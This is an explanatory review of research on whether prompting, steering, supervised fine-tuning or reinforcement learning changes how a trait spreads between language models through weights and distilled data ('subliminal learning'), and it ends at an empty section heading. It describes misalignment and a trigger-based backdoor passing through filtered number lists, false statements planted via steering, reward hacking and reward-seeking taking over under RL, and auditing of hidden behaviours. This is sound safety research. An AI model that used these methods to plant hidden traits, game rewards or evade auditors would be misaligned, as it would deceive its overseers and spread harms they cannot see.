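# Does the way a trait is induced in a model change how it spreads through training?

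## Four ways to give a model a trait, and what it means for the trait to spread

In research on language models, a trait is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour that researchers can measure across many prompts, such as a preference, a false belief, a tone of voice or a habit of cheating on tasks. Developers add some traits on purpose, and others are accidents of training. Both kinds may spread to other models, because developers build new models from the weights of old ones and train new models on text that old ones produced. How the first model acquired a trait may affect whether the trait spreads, how long it lasts and how easily an outsider can find it.

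A preference for owls is a convenient example because it is harmless and easy to measure, and researchers have often put similar preferences into models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) measures the strength of a preference by asking a model 50 short questions, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", 128 times each and calculating the share of answers that contain the animal's name. On this measure, a model has the owl trait when its share is well above the same model's share before any intervention.

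### What each method changes

A language model reads a text, its context, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) using a stack of layers. The weights, millions or billions of numbers that training sets, determine what each layer does. The activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a particular text. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the methods by what they change: prompting changes the input, steering changes the activations, and fine-tuning, which they take to include reinforcement learning, changes the weights.

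A developer can prompt a model to prefer owls by placing an instruction before the conversation. Hadley and Gultepe's instruction begins, "You absolutely love owls. You think about owls all the time." The instruction changes the model's answers by changing the text it processes, without changing its weights.

Steering changes the model's computation partway through and leaves the text alone. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, steering replaces it with h + αv, where v is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. To find v, Hadley and Gultepe gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by each of 55 animals and recorded the activations at the point where the answer begins. They then subtracted the average over all 55 from the activations for the animal they wanted. For owls, the result is roughly what separates owls from animals in general. They added this vector after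 layer 14 of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with a strength of 8. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a vector that researchers instead trained on 50 examples of the desired answers, with the model's weights frozen, and then added at nearly every layer.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies finished texts, such as questions about favourite animals with "owl" as the answer, and adjusts the model's weights to make those texts more probable. Training minimises −Σ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The texts need not be examples of the behaviour. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had one model write documents presenting a certain animal as the one people love most, and fine-tuned another model on them. This variant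 is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

Much fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to save memory and compute. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B and A at rank 8 together hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. The trait is then stored in B and A, which the developer can keep separate or merge permanently into W.

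Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes the weights, but the developer supplies a score instead of an answer. The model produces its own answers, a reward function r rates them, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives a common form of the objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, a penalty that discourages drift. For the owl trait, r could be 1 when the answer names an owl and 0 otherwise. If the model never named an owl, this training would have nothing to reinforce, a problem SFT does not have. The two methods can be similar, though. *RL's Razor* (2025) points out that one simple form of RL amounts to sampling answers from the model and running SFT on the correct ones, so it differs from ordinary SFT in that the model writes the answers it is trained on.

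### Two routes: weights and data

The owl preference disappears when the developer removes the system prompt or stops adding the vector. Someone who copies the weights of a prompted or steered model therefore gets a model without the trait, unless they also copy the prompt or vector and apply it. A derivative model, made by fine-tuning those weights or merging them with another model's, also starts without the trait. A prompted or steered trait can spread only through data, when another model trains on text that the first model produced under the prompt or vector.

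A trait that SFT or RL has put into the weights can spread through both the weights and the model's outputs. Models derived from those weights start with the trait, and any model trained on the outputs may pick it up as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from commercial products. RL rewarded goblin metaphors under one personality's system prompt. The metaphors then appeared without that prompt, and investigators found many examples of them in the fine-tuning data of a later model.

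In the standard experiment on the data route, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025, *Subliminal Learning*) prompted or fine-tuned a base model to prefer owls, then had this teacher continue lists of numbers. A filter removed every answer that broke a strict format, so that no mention of owls could remain. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal. The student showed an increased preference for owls. This is the best-known example of what they called subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that has no visible connection to it.

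Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, and it has two main forms. In the hard-label form, the student trains on text the teacher produced. In the soft-label form, it trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information per word. Tang and colleagues used both, and in their soft-label runs the student wrote the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for it. A student can therefore take on a teacher's trait without training on any text the teacher wrote.

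Distillation can also make a prompted trait permanent. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes this procedure, called context distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the prompt in its context, and another copy, without the prompt, is trained to give the same probabilities. This trains the model to answer as it would with a prompt such as "You absolutely love owls" in its context, whereas fine-tuning on that sentence makes the model more likely to produce similar sentences. The number experiment with a prompted teacher is a special case of context distillation in which the training inputs have nothing to do with the prompt.

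The trained version of a trait can even be stronger than the prompted version. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for classifying harmful messages. A small Llama model scored 30.7% without the prompt and 69.5% with it. After ordinary context distillation, it scored 83.3% without the prompt. This was a gain in skill at one task, and the training inputs came from that same task, so it is weak evidence about whether a trained preference for owls would also be stronger than a prompted one.

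### Converting one kind of trait into another

Context distillation transfers a trait from the prompt into the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) instead turns a prompt into a vector, v, which is the average difference in activations between running the model with a trait-inducing system prompt and with a neutral one. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering during RL so that the variation from steering shapes what the weights learn and the behaviour lasts longer.

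A vector can also be added directly to the parameters. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes a typical step inside a layer as Wh + b, where W is a matrix, h is the incoming activations, and b is a constant vector called the bias. Adding αv to the result is the same as changing b to b + αv. Steering adds the same αv for every input, while LoRA adds BAh, which depends on the incoming activations. A fine-tuned trait can therefore switch on in some contexts and stay off in others more readily than a steered one.

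This is compatible with the claim in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, because that claim is about the weight matrices. A matrix only multiplies its input, so it cannot add a constant. A bias term can, but many open models, including the Llama family, leave bias terms out, so an engineer would have to add them. Glass and colleagues instead rescale each matrix along a chosen unit direction d, replacing W with W + a·ddᵀW, where a positive a amplifies that direction and a negative a suppresses it. This conversion works, but it changes the trait slightly. Applied to an owl direction, it would strengthen an owl signal that was already there and do nothing where there was none.

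### Persistence, transfer and detectability

"Spread" covers several outcomes, and a method could do well on one and badly on another.

Persistence is how much of a trait survives further training or other pressure. Glass and colleagues measure it as the change that remains divided by the change that the intervention first produced:

P = (base − after further training) / (base − just after the intervention)

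A value of 1 means that the whole effect survived, and 0 means that the model returned to its old behaviour. One of their Llama models refused 97% of harmful requests before a refusal-suppressing edit to its weights and 8% after it. Further SFT brought refusals back to 63%, which gives P = 0.38. P can also measure transfer through weights, because a fine-tuned derivative is the model after further training. For a trait induced by a prompt, P depends on whether the prompt is still there at the second measurement, so it needs a stated convention.

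Transfer through data needs a different measure, because fine-tuning on almost anything can slightly change a model's favourite animal. Tang and colleagues use identical settings to train a control student on numbers from a teacher without the trait. They define transfer as the probability that the student names the target animal minus the probability that the control does. If 30% of the student's answers named owls and 12% of the control's did, the transfer would be 18 percentage points.

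Detectability is how often an investigator who does not know the trait identifies it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent with auditing tools as the investigator and tests it on 56 models with hidden behaviours that direct questions do not reveal. The success rate depends on both the trait and the investigator's tools. For example, an investigator who can compare the model with its predecessor has an easier job than one who has only the model.

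### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

If a prompted owl teacher passes on its preference more strongly than a fine-tuned one, the method may be the reason, or the prompt may simply have produced a stronger preference. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) treat strength as the central confounder when they compare how easily investigators find traits. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training data until differently trained versions of a model showed the trait about equally often, nearly all within six percentage points of a reference version. Prompted versions still showed the trait in up to 12.5% of answers where it did not belong, compared with an average of 0.14% for the trained versions. Versions that show a trait equally often on relevant questions can therefore differ in how often they show it elsewhere.

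Two teachers can have a trait equally strongly and still pass on different amounts of it. Tang and colleagues moved the sentences about the favourite animal from the end of each synthetic document to the start. The resulting teachers were about as biased as before but passed on much less of the bias, even though the method was the same. A gap between one prompted teacher and one fine-tuned teacher could also come from a detail of how each was made, so several versions of each are needed before the method itself becomes the likely explanation.

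The base model matters at least as much as the method. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer through number lists between models with different bases. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was much weaker than transfer between models with the same base. When teacher and student were copies of the same small Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain among those students of 35.3 points. When the two came from different random starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Researchers who changed the base model along with the method could easily mistake the base model's effect for the method's.

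The amount of data also matters. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that more data can make a teacher's trait easier to recover from the student. *Imprinting* (2026) matched its data carefully. Three teachers answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept a question only if every teacher, and a control, had answered it correctly at least once. Each student therefore trained on the same questions and the same number of answers. Hadley and Gultepe came close to matching theirs, giving every student 30,000 number lists, but in their Llama experiments the students of prompted teachers went through the lists twice and the students of steered teachers once. Their results can show that both methods work, but are a poor guide to which works better on Llama.

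This requirement can conflict with the need for equal strength, since Szablewski and colleagues varied data volume as one way to adjust strength. A transfer experiment can resolve the conflict by letting the teachers' training differ as much as equal strength requires while holding the students' data fixed. Persistence experiments have to match the later training instead. Glass and colleagues ran SFT for 1,024 steps on one dataset and RL for about 420 steps on another, and they warn against attributing the difference in outcome to the training method. No known study puts the same trait into the same base model by all four methods with these conditions equal, so a ranking of all four has to combine results from separate experiments.

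## What the mathematics predicts for each method

No theory covers all four methods either. One theorem applies to teachers whose weights have changed, an approximation applies to prompts, and several growth equations apply to RL. Each makes definite predictions within its range, but only the approximation for prompts addresses whether a trait can pass between unrelated models.

### Students that share their teacher's starting weights

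Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. The core of the argument is short if the changes are small enough to treat as linear.

Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + δ the teacher's weights, so that δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student reduces half the squared gap between the outputs, with step size η, its weights move by

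student's step = η JᵀJδ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. The product is zero only if Jδ = 0, meaning the teacher's change did not affect its outputs on those inputs. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about. Language models learn from probabilities instead of squared gaps, which puts an extra matrix between Jᵀ and J, but that matrix cannot make the product negative. When the student trains on sampled text, the result holds for the average over many samples but can fail for a single one.

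Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its owl score is b, and its score for some quirk in number lists, such as a slight excess of sevens, is a + b. Fine-tuning the teacher on owls raises b to 1, so δ = (0, 1) and the quirk score also rises to 1. The student starts from the same zero weights and trains only on the quirk score, for which J = (1, 1). With η = 0.1, its first step is (0.1, 0.1), which raises its owl score to 0.1. If it trains until its quirk score matches the teacher's, its weights end at (0.5, 0.5), and it has half the teacher's owl score even though it never trained on a question about animals.

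A student can move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring the trait. Suppose that the owl score is a − b, the teacher's change is (2, 1) and the student's first step is (0, 0.1). The inner product of the step and the teacher's change is 0.1, which is positive as the theorem requires, but the student's owl score has fallen by 0.1. This cannot happen if the teacher's change was itself one small gradient step on the trait, because the change then points in the direction in which the trait rises fastest, and a small step that has a positive inner product with it also raises the trait. A teacher fine-tuned briefly on owl answers is close to this case. A teacher that came to like owls as a by-product of long RL on coding tasks is not, so the theorem gives much less assurance that its students will like owls.

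Beyond that, the theorem implies that two teachers with the same δ have the same effect on a student, whether δ came from SFT or RL. Any difference between the effects of an SFT teacher and an RL teacher must come from the direction of δ or from how far δ shifts their answers to the training inputs.

Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea outside language models, on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits without training on any images of digits or any of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes. In their language model experiments, animal preferences also passed through number lists between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which they think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint. Both results fit the theorem's condition about starting weights.

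The condition is a poor fit for the paper's best-known experiment, however, because the owl teacher was a prompted model. It had the same weights as the student, so δ = 0, and their outputs differed only because of the prompt. A weight change might reproduce the prompt's effect on number lists, in which case the student would move towards that change. But the theorem does not show that a model with that change would prefer owls when asked about animals.

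Steering is an intermediate case. It is equivalent to changing a bias term, so a steered teacher has a δ, but only in the bias. If the student trains only its weight matrices, as it must when it has no bias terms, its step and δ share no coordinates. Their inner product is then zero, and the guarantee does not predict transfer. Transfer from steered teachers may still occur, but it needs another explanation.

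The theorem also covers only a single tiny step, whereas real students take thousands, and it gives the direction of the movement but not its size. With LoRA, the student can change its weights only through the small matrices B and A. The argument still works if teacher and student begin with identical copies of B and A, but the inner product can be negative if they begin with different random ones.

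### Prompts as directions

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the model's probabilities instead of its weights, which lets them treat prompts directly. Their central hypothesis is that

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here s is the system prompt, p is the user's prompt and r is the response. The function φ turns a system prompt into a vector, and ψ turns a prompt and response into a vector of the same length. The log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every possible pair of prompt and response. The hypothesis is that this table has low rank, so that vectors with roughly 10,000 entries reproduce most of it. Syla and Li (2026) describe the evidence in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes with the same title as the paper. Golowich and colleagues had earlier found that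 the error shrinks as a power law as the vectors get longer. The pattern was absent in untrained networks and emerged during pretraining.

On this account, the owl prompt corresponds to a direction, v = φ(owl prompt) − φ(no prompt). The prompt changes the log-probability of any response by about v · ψ(p, r). A researcher can measure this change without knowing either vector by taking the response's log-probability with the prompt and subtracting its log-probability without it.

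For the teacher's number lists, the measured difference is positive on average, because the teacher sampled them under the prompt and so tended to produce lists that the prompt made more likely. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prompted and unprompted distributions, which is zero if the prompt leaves the distribution of number lists unchanged and positive otherwise.

The student then trains on these lists without the prompt. SFT maximises the sum of log Pr(r | p), which is approximately φ(no prompt) · Σψ, where Σψ is the sum of the vectors for all the training examples. Syla and Li's working hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(no prompt) and barely changes ψ. The student's default vector therefore moves in the direction of Σψ, and the inner product of that movement with v is proportional to the sum of the small positive differences. As a result, the student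 behaves somewhat as though the owl prompt were present.

Each example contributes very little, so the explanation depends on these contributions adding up over many examples. Suppose each example's vector has a component of 0.01 along the owl direction and a component of 1 in some random other direction. After 100 examples, the owl components add up to 1, while the random components partly cancel and add up to about 10. After 30,000 examples, the totals are 300 and about 173. The owl component is now the larger one, even though a reader would find almost no sign of it in any single example.

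The cancellation fails if the examples have something else in common. Aden-Ali and colleagues consider this a weakness of SFT datasets, whose examples often all push the model towards some other behaviour. They therefore work mainly with preference data. Each prompt in such data has a preferred and a rejected response, and training raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Subtracting the two responses' vectors removes much of what they share. Their method, logit-linear selection, scores every pair in an ordinary preference dataset by how much a system prompt strengthens the preference for the preferred response, and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. When the system prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, students trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish.

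In this procedure, the trait reaches the student even though the prompted model only selects from existing texts. An investigator looking for the source of a trait would therefore have to consider the models that filtered the training data as well as those that wrote it.

The selected data also work on students from other model families. The log-linear account predicts this if, as its proponents assume, ψ is approximately the same in different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* confirmed the result with two other traits, using pairs selected from the Tulu 2.5 preference dataset. Every student trained on these pairs became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on which trait the pairs were selected for, than students trained on a random subset.

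Cloud and colleagues' number lists, by contrast, did not reliably transfer traits between unrelated models. The weight theorem does not cover such pairs, so it is consistent with both findings. The number-list result is harder to explain with the log-linear account. Perhaps ψ is similar across models for ordinary conversation but much less so for arbitrary digits, where a model's habits have little to do with meaning. That would reconcile the results, but we cannot predict where the similarity should break down from the assumption of a shared ψ alone.

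The mathematics also leaves out optimisation. Two datasets with the same Σψ should have the same effect, yet details of training can change the outcome. *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right ...* compared LoRA ranks in both settings with the same tuning procedure. With number lists, low ranks needed far less unique data than high ranks. With log-linear selection, transfer instead grew with rank. Neither the theorem nor the log-linear account explains this difference.

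A prompt moves a model's vector from φ(no prompt) to φ(owl prompt), and fine-tuning can move the default vector to the same place. If it does, the prompted and fine-tuned teachers produce the same distribution of text, so the text gives a student no information about which method was used. This holds even without the log-linear approximation, because a student in hard-label distillation receives only text from its teacher. If two teachers love owls equally but pass on different amounts of the preference, they must differ in what they write in response to the training prompts, so the method matters to the extent that it affects those responses.

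### How a trait grows under reinforcement learning

In RL the model trains on its own answers, so we can follow the trait's spread by tracking p, the share of answers that show it. Suppose answers with the trait earn A more reward on average than answers without it. Natural policy gradient is a form of RL that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities. Under this method, each strategy's logit, the score that determines its probability, grows at a rate equal to the strategy's reward minus the average reward (*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, 2026).

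With two strategies, the average is the same for both and cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. The difference between the logits is the log-odds of the trait, so

d/dt log(p / (1 − p)) = ηA

The log-odds rise in a straight line, so p follows the S-shaped curve that biologists use for the spread of an advantageous gene. The time to reach 50% is log((1 − p₀) / p₀) / (ηA), where p₀ is the starting share. If ηA = 0.01 per step, a trait that starts at 1% needs about 460 steps and one that starts at 10% needs about 220, a little less than half as many.

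Plain policy gradient multiplies each strategy's growth rate by its own probability, so rare strategies grow much more slowly at first. The trait's log-odds rise at 2ηA·p(1 − p) under this method and at 2η(1 − p) under SFT on texts that all show the trait. The RL rate is the SFT rate multiplied by Ap, so RL is slower when the trait is rare or the reward barely favours it. With a reward for naming owls (A = 1) and η = 0.01, these equations give the following numbers of steps to reach 50%.

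| Starting share | SFT | RL, natural gradient | RL, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 395 | 691 | about 50,600 |
| 1% | 279 | 460 | about 5,410 |
| 10% | 154 | 220 | 664 |

Natural and plain policy gradient steps differ in size, so it is best to compare values within each RL column rather than between the two. Under plain policy gradient, a trait that starts at 10% rises about eight times as fast as one that starts at 1%. Sampling puts rare traits at a further disadvantage. If the model writes eight answers to each question, a trait at 1% is absent from all eight about 92% of the time, compared with about 43% for a trait at 10%. A developer who wants RL to find a rare behaviour therefore has good reason to start with some SFT.

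Grader mistakes can make the reward advantage A negative or misleadingly positive. If a grader passes 90% of honest solutions and 20% of fake ones, honesty has an advantage of 0.7 instead of 1, so it spreads more slowly. If the grader passes fakes more often than honest work, cheating spreads. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies the effect of such mistakes with a similar natural-selection model of GRPO, a common RL algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question.

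Traits can also spread when the reward has nothing to do with them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when the answers that training favours tend to show more of the trait. The remaining term measures how much the trait score of a given answer changes. It is zero for any trait that can be scored from the text alone, but it may matter for a trait defined by internal activations, since training can change how the model represents the same answer. For two strategies under natural policy gradient, the covariance is ηA·p(1 − p), which gives the S-shaped growth above.

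Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test when the training hints were right at least half the time, but not when they were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it brings no extra reward. The Price equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement mainly shows that the quantities can be estimated well from samples. The researchers state that the equation accounts for changes after the fact and does not forecast them, because a forecast would also require knowing how the covariance will change during training.

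The equation also applies to SFT, where the covariance depends on the texts that the developer supplies. The developer can read those texts in advance, whereas in RL the association between trait and reward depends on what the model happens to write.

### What happens when the reward is indifferent

Many traits make no difference to reward. A model can solve a coding problem equally well whether or not it calls bugs goblins. Under natural policy gradient, the log-odds of such a trait don't change, because A = 0. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* shows that they can change under plain policy gradient. If two strategies earn the same high reward and a third earns less, the more common of the two good strategies grows faster, because each update is proportional to how often the model uses the strategy. The ratio of the more common strategy to the less common one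 keeps rising until the model has almost no wrong answers left to correct.

A trait that SFT put into a model could therefore become stronger during later RL that never rewarded it. Chance can have the same effect. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with the two good strategies equal ended up favouring different ones, depending on which the model sampled early. The runs diverged more with small batches and a high learning rate. A single RL run is therefore weak evidence about what a reward function tends to produce.

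One simulation compares honest work, which earns an average reward of 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, with a hack that always earns 1. If the two start out equally common, the hack takes over. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first, and a short training run would suggest that the problem had gone away, but the hack still takes over with enough further training. In this mathematical model, the starting share determines the route and the timing, but the behavior with the highest reward always takes over eventually.

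The same equations apply to motives. Geodesic simulates an aligned and a misaligned motive that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The training curves are identical whichever motive is more common at the start, but only the runs that begin mostly aligned generalise well. This analysis assumes one task and a handful of separate strategies, each with its own adjustable score. In a real network the strategies share weights, so an update to one can strengthen or weaken another.

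### Why varied training may favour general strategies

With many tasks, a strategy's growth depends on how many of them it helps with. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked the framework in several RL pipelines. An environment is a type of task with its own way of scoring answers. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reasoning about what will earn reward.

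Compute has to be fixed for this comparison, as a simple example shows. If a model gets 1,000 updates in one environment, a trick specific to that environment has 1,000 chances to improve. If those updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick has only ten. A general strategy also gets ten updates in each environment, plus whatever carries over from the other 990. If a tenth of each update carries over, the general strategy gets the equivalent of 109 updates in each environment. If nothing carries over, it has no advantage over the local tricks.

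*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, covers reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. The toy model divides answers into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. Each group has its own skill level, which improves faster the more often the trained model uses that approach. In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate if it starts with higher skill, or if its skill improves quickly enough to catch up. When updates carry over between environments, adding environments has the same effect as speeding up learning. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still dominate if there were enough environments. The boundary between the cases where it dominated and those where it didn't was roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

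The result depends on reward-seeking being useful on average and carrying over at least as well as local skills do. One reader of the post objected that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, because a model that has worked out what the grader wants still has to know how to do the task. Extra reasoning about the grader would then take effort without improving the result. The toy model also assumes that the skill a model gains at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help it when it does think about reward, which the post calls probably unrealistic.

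If the boundary exists in real models, SFT and RL would interact in a way that comparing the two methods would not reveal. Fine-tuning that raised reward-seeking from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100 might leave it too rare for most tests to detect, but greatly reduce the variety of training that RL needs to make reward-seeking dominant.

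## Experiments that give teachers the same trait in different ways

To test whether the way a trait is induced affects how much of it reaches the student, researchers have to change only how the teacher gets the trait. A few groups have done this for prompting and steering. Fine-tuned teachers have mostly been tested in separate experiments with other traits, and no experiment in this section used a teacher that acquired its trait through RL.

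### Prompted preferences and fine-tuned misalignment

Cloud and colleagues used three kinds of training data: number lists, computer code and step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems. They compared the students with the initial model and with control students fine-tuned on numbers that the initial model wrote without a system prompt. Students of prompted GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Cloud and colleagues found no traces of the preferences in the data when they searched it using language models as classifiers and read many examples themselves.

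For misalignment, the researchers used a different kind of teacher, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such fine-tuning can make a model misaligned well beyond coding. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's number lists, and kept only its mathematical reasoning traces that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. Students trained on this data still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

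In these main experiments, the method changes along with the trait. The animal and tree results come from prompted teachers, and the misalignment results come from fine-tuned ones. The scores also differ, since one counts answers that name an owl and the other counts answers that a judge considers misaligned. We therefore can't use a gap between the two sets of results to compare prompting with fine-tuning.

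Cloud and colleagues repeated the number experiment with teachers that had been fine-tuned on questions about favourite animals instead of given a system prompt. The students still picked up the teachers' preferences, so subliminal learning does not depend on a system prompt. But they did not match the fine-tuned and prompted teachers for strength of preference, so the results cannot show which method spreads a preference more effectively.

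For some traits no such ranking is possible, because a prompt barely produces the trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. A student trained on this teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions reached 59.8%. The best system prompt they could write raised the original model's accuracy to only 29.8%, so a prompted teacher would have had almost no extra skill to pass on.

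The same researchers did give one trait to teachers in two ways, by fine-tuning and by steering. The trait was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here, the model answers in French if the question mentions a female name and in English otherwise. Students of the fine-tuned teachers answered in French on 23.5% of the questions with female names. The student of a steered teacher did so on 17.0% at its peak and 8.5% at the end of training. None of the students ever answered in French on questions with male names or no names.

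Fine-tuning's apparent modest advantage may have other causes, because almost everything else differed as well. The students of the fine-tuned teachers learned from next-token probabilities on about 90,000 number lists, which the researchers had selected as the half most characteristic of the teacher. The steered teacher's student learned from sampled text alone and had 4.5 million lists. The two kinds of student also used different LoRA ranks and trained different layers. The result still shows that a constant vector can give a model a conditional trait. Presumably the later layers combine the vector with the rest of the context, so adding the same vector everywhere need not change behaviour everywhere.

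### Prompted against steered teachers

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) compared prompted and steered teachers directly. They used four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini) and 17 traits, with four random seeds for each. Nine traits were preferences for an animal, and the other eight were tendencies towards a particular statement, such as "AI is superior to humans" or "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple".

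For the animals, the prompted teachers received the usual instruction to love the animal. For the steered teachers, Morgulis and Hewitt froze the model and trained a single vector to maximize the probability of the target answer. They added this vector at nearly every layer while the teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded any answer containing anything but numbers. Each student was a fresh copy of the same model, trained for four passes over 10,000 lists with rank-8 LoRA.

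They scored an animal preference by how often the animal appeared in the first five tokens of an answer. For the statements, they measured the probability that the student assigned to each token of the statement, because a student almost never produces one in full.

Steered teachers transferred both the animal preferences and the statements more strongly than prompted teachers did in all four models. Prompted teachers clearly transferred animal preferences only in Qwen and did not transfer the statements. With steering, the probability of the statements rose consistently but stayed low. Results also varied enough between seeds that a trait could transfer strongly in one run and fail to transfer in another.

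Students trained on the steered data also acquired the traits under conditions that other researchers had thought unsuitable. This happened when Morgulis and Hewitt updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also happened when they used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to every weight, instead of the usual optimiser, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With SGD, they had to search for suitable settings and use learning rates between 0.3 and 1, hundreds or thousands of times higher than the rates they used with Adam.

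Morgulis and Hewitt then tried to recover the teacher's vector from the number lists. They froze the base model, added one trainable vector to its activations, and adjusted that vector to make the model reproduce the lists as well as possible. Training also set the vector's strength and the range of layers it was added to. The recovered vector pointed in much the same direction as the original, while vectors trained on numbers from an unsteered model barely resembled it.

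To find out what a recovered vector encoded, they added it at increasing strengths while the model answered 20 neutral questions such as "Who are you?" At a suitable strength, the model with the Obama vector repeated that Barack Obama was the CEO of Apple. They gave GPT-4o the answers but not the trait and had it guess what the vector encoded, then used a separate model to compare each guess with the actual trait. The guesses were generally accurate, though less so for statements than for animals.

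So the lists held far more information about the statements than the students' answers revealed. Morgulis and Hewitt suggest that the student's existing beliefs and safety training suppress the behaviour. If so, a student that appears not to have acquired a trait may have moved most of the way towards it. However, their method assumes a teacher steered with one fixed vector across a continuous band of layers, and in preliminary tests it failed on data from prompted teachers.

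### Whether steering itself is the advantage

The comparison favours steering for reasons that have little to do with steering itself. Morgulis and Hewitt optimised each steering vector to produce the target answer on the same questions they later used to test the student. They did not optimise the prompts, which were fixed sentences with the animal's name filled in.

Morgulis and Hewitt also set the steering strength to the highest value at which the teacher could still do the number task. At high strengths, these vectors make a model repeat the target phrase whatever the question is. A prompt has no comparable strength setting, and they did not adjust the vector until the two teachers named the animal equally often. They therefore compared steering near its maximum strength with prompting at whatever strength one wording produced.

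The statements put prompting at a further disadvantage because the system prompt told the teacher to answer every query with the statement. The filter would have removed any answer that followed this instruction, so the surviving lists came from times when the teacher ignored it. Those lists may well contain less of the trait than lists from a teacher with a gentler prompt would have.

Other researchers built their vectors differently and got the opposite ranking. Hadley and Gultepe steered with averaged differences in activations and found that students of prompted teachers acquired the trait about as well as students of steered ones, or better. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also averaged activation differences, between answers with and without a system prompt. Their steered teachers openly praised the target in the training data, and even with all of that praise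 left in, the data transferred less than filtered data from prompted teachers. However, the steered comparison involved students from other base models, which probably put the vector at a disadvantage.

The studies therefore rank steering and prompting in opposite orders, and the most obvious difference between them is how the researchers made the vector. An optimised vector at full strength transfers a preference better than an ordinary prompt, but the experiments do not show that steering generally transfers better than prompting. A fairer test would match the teachers' strength or optimise the prompt as thoroughly as the vector.

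### Transfer as steering gets stronger

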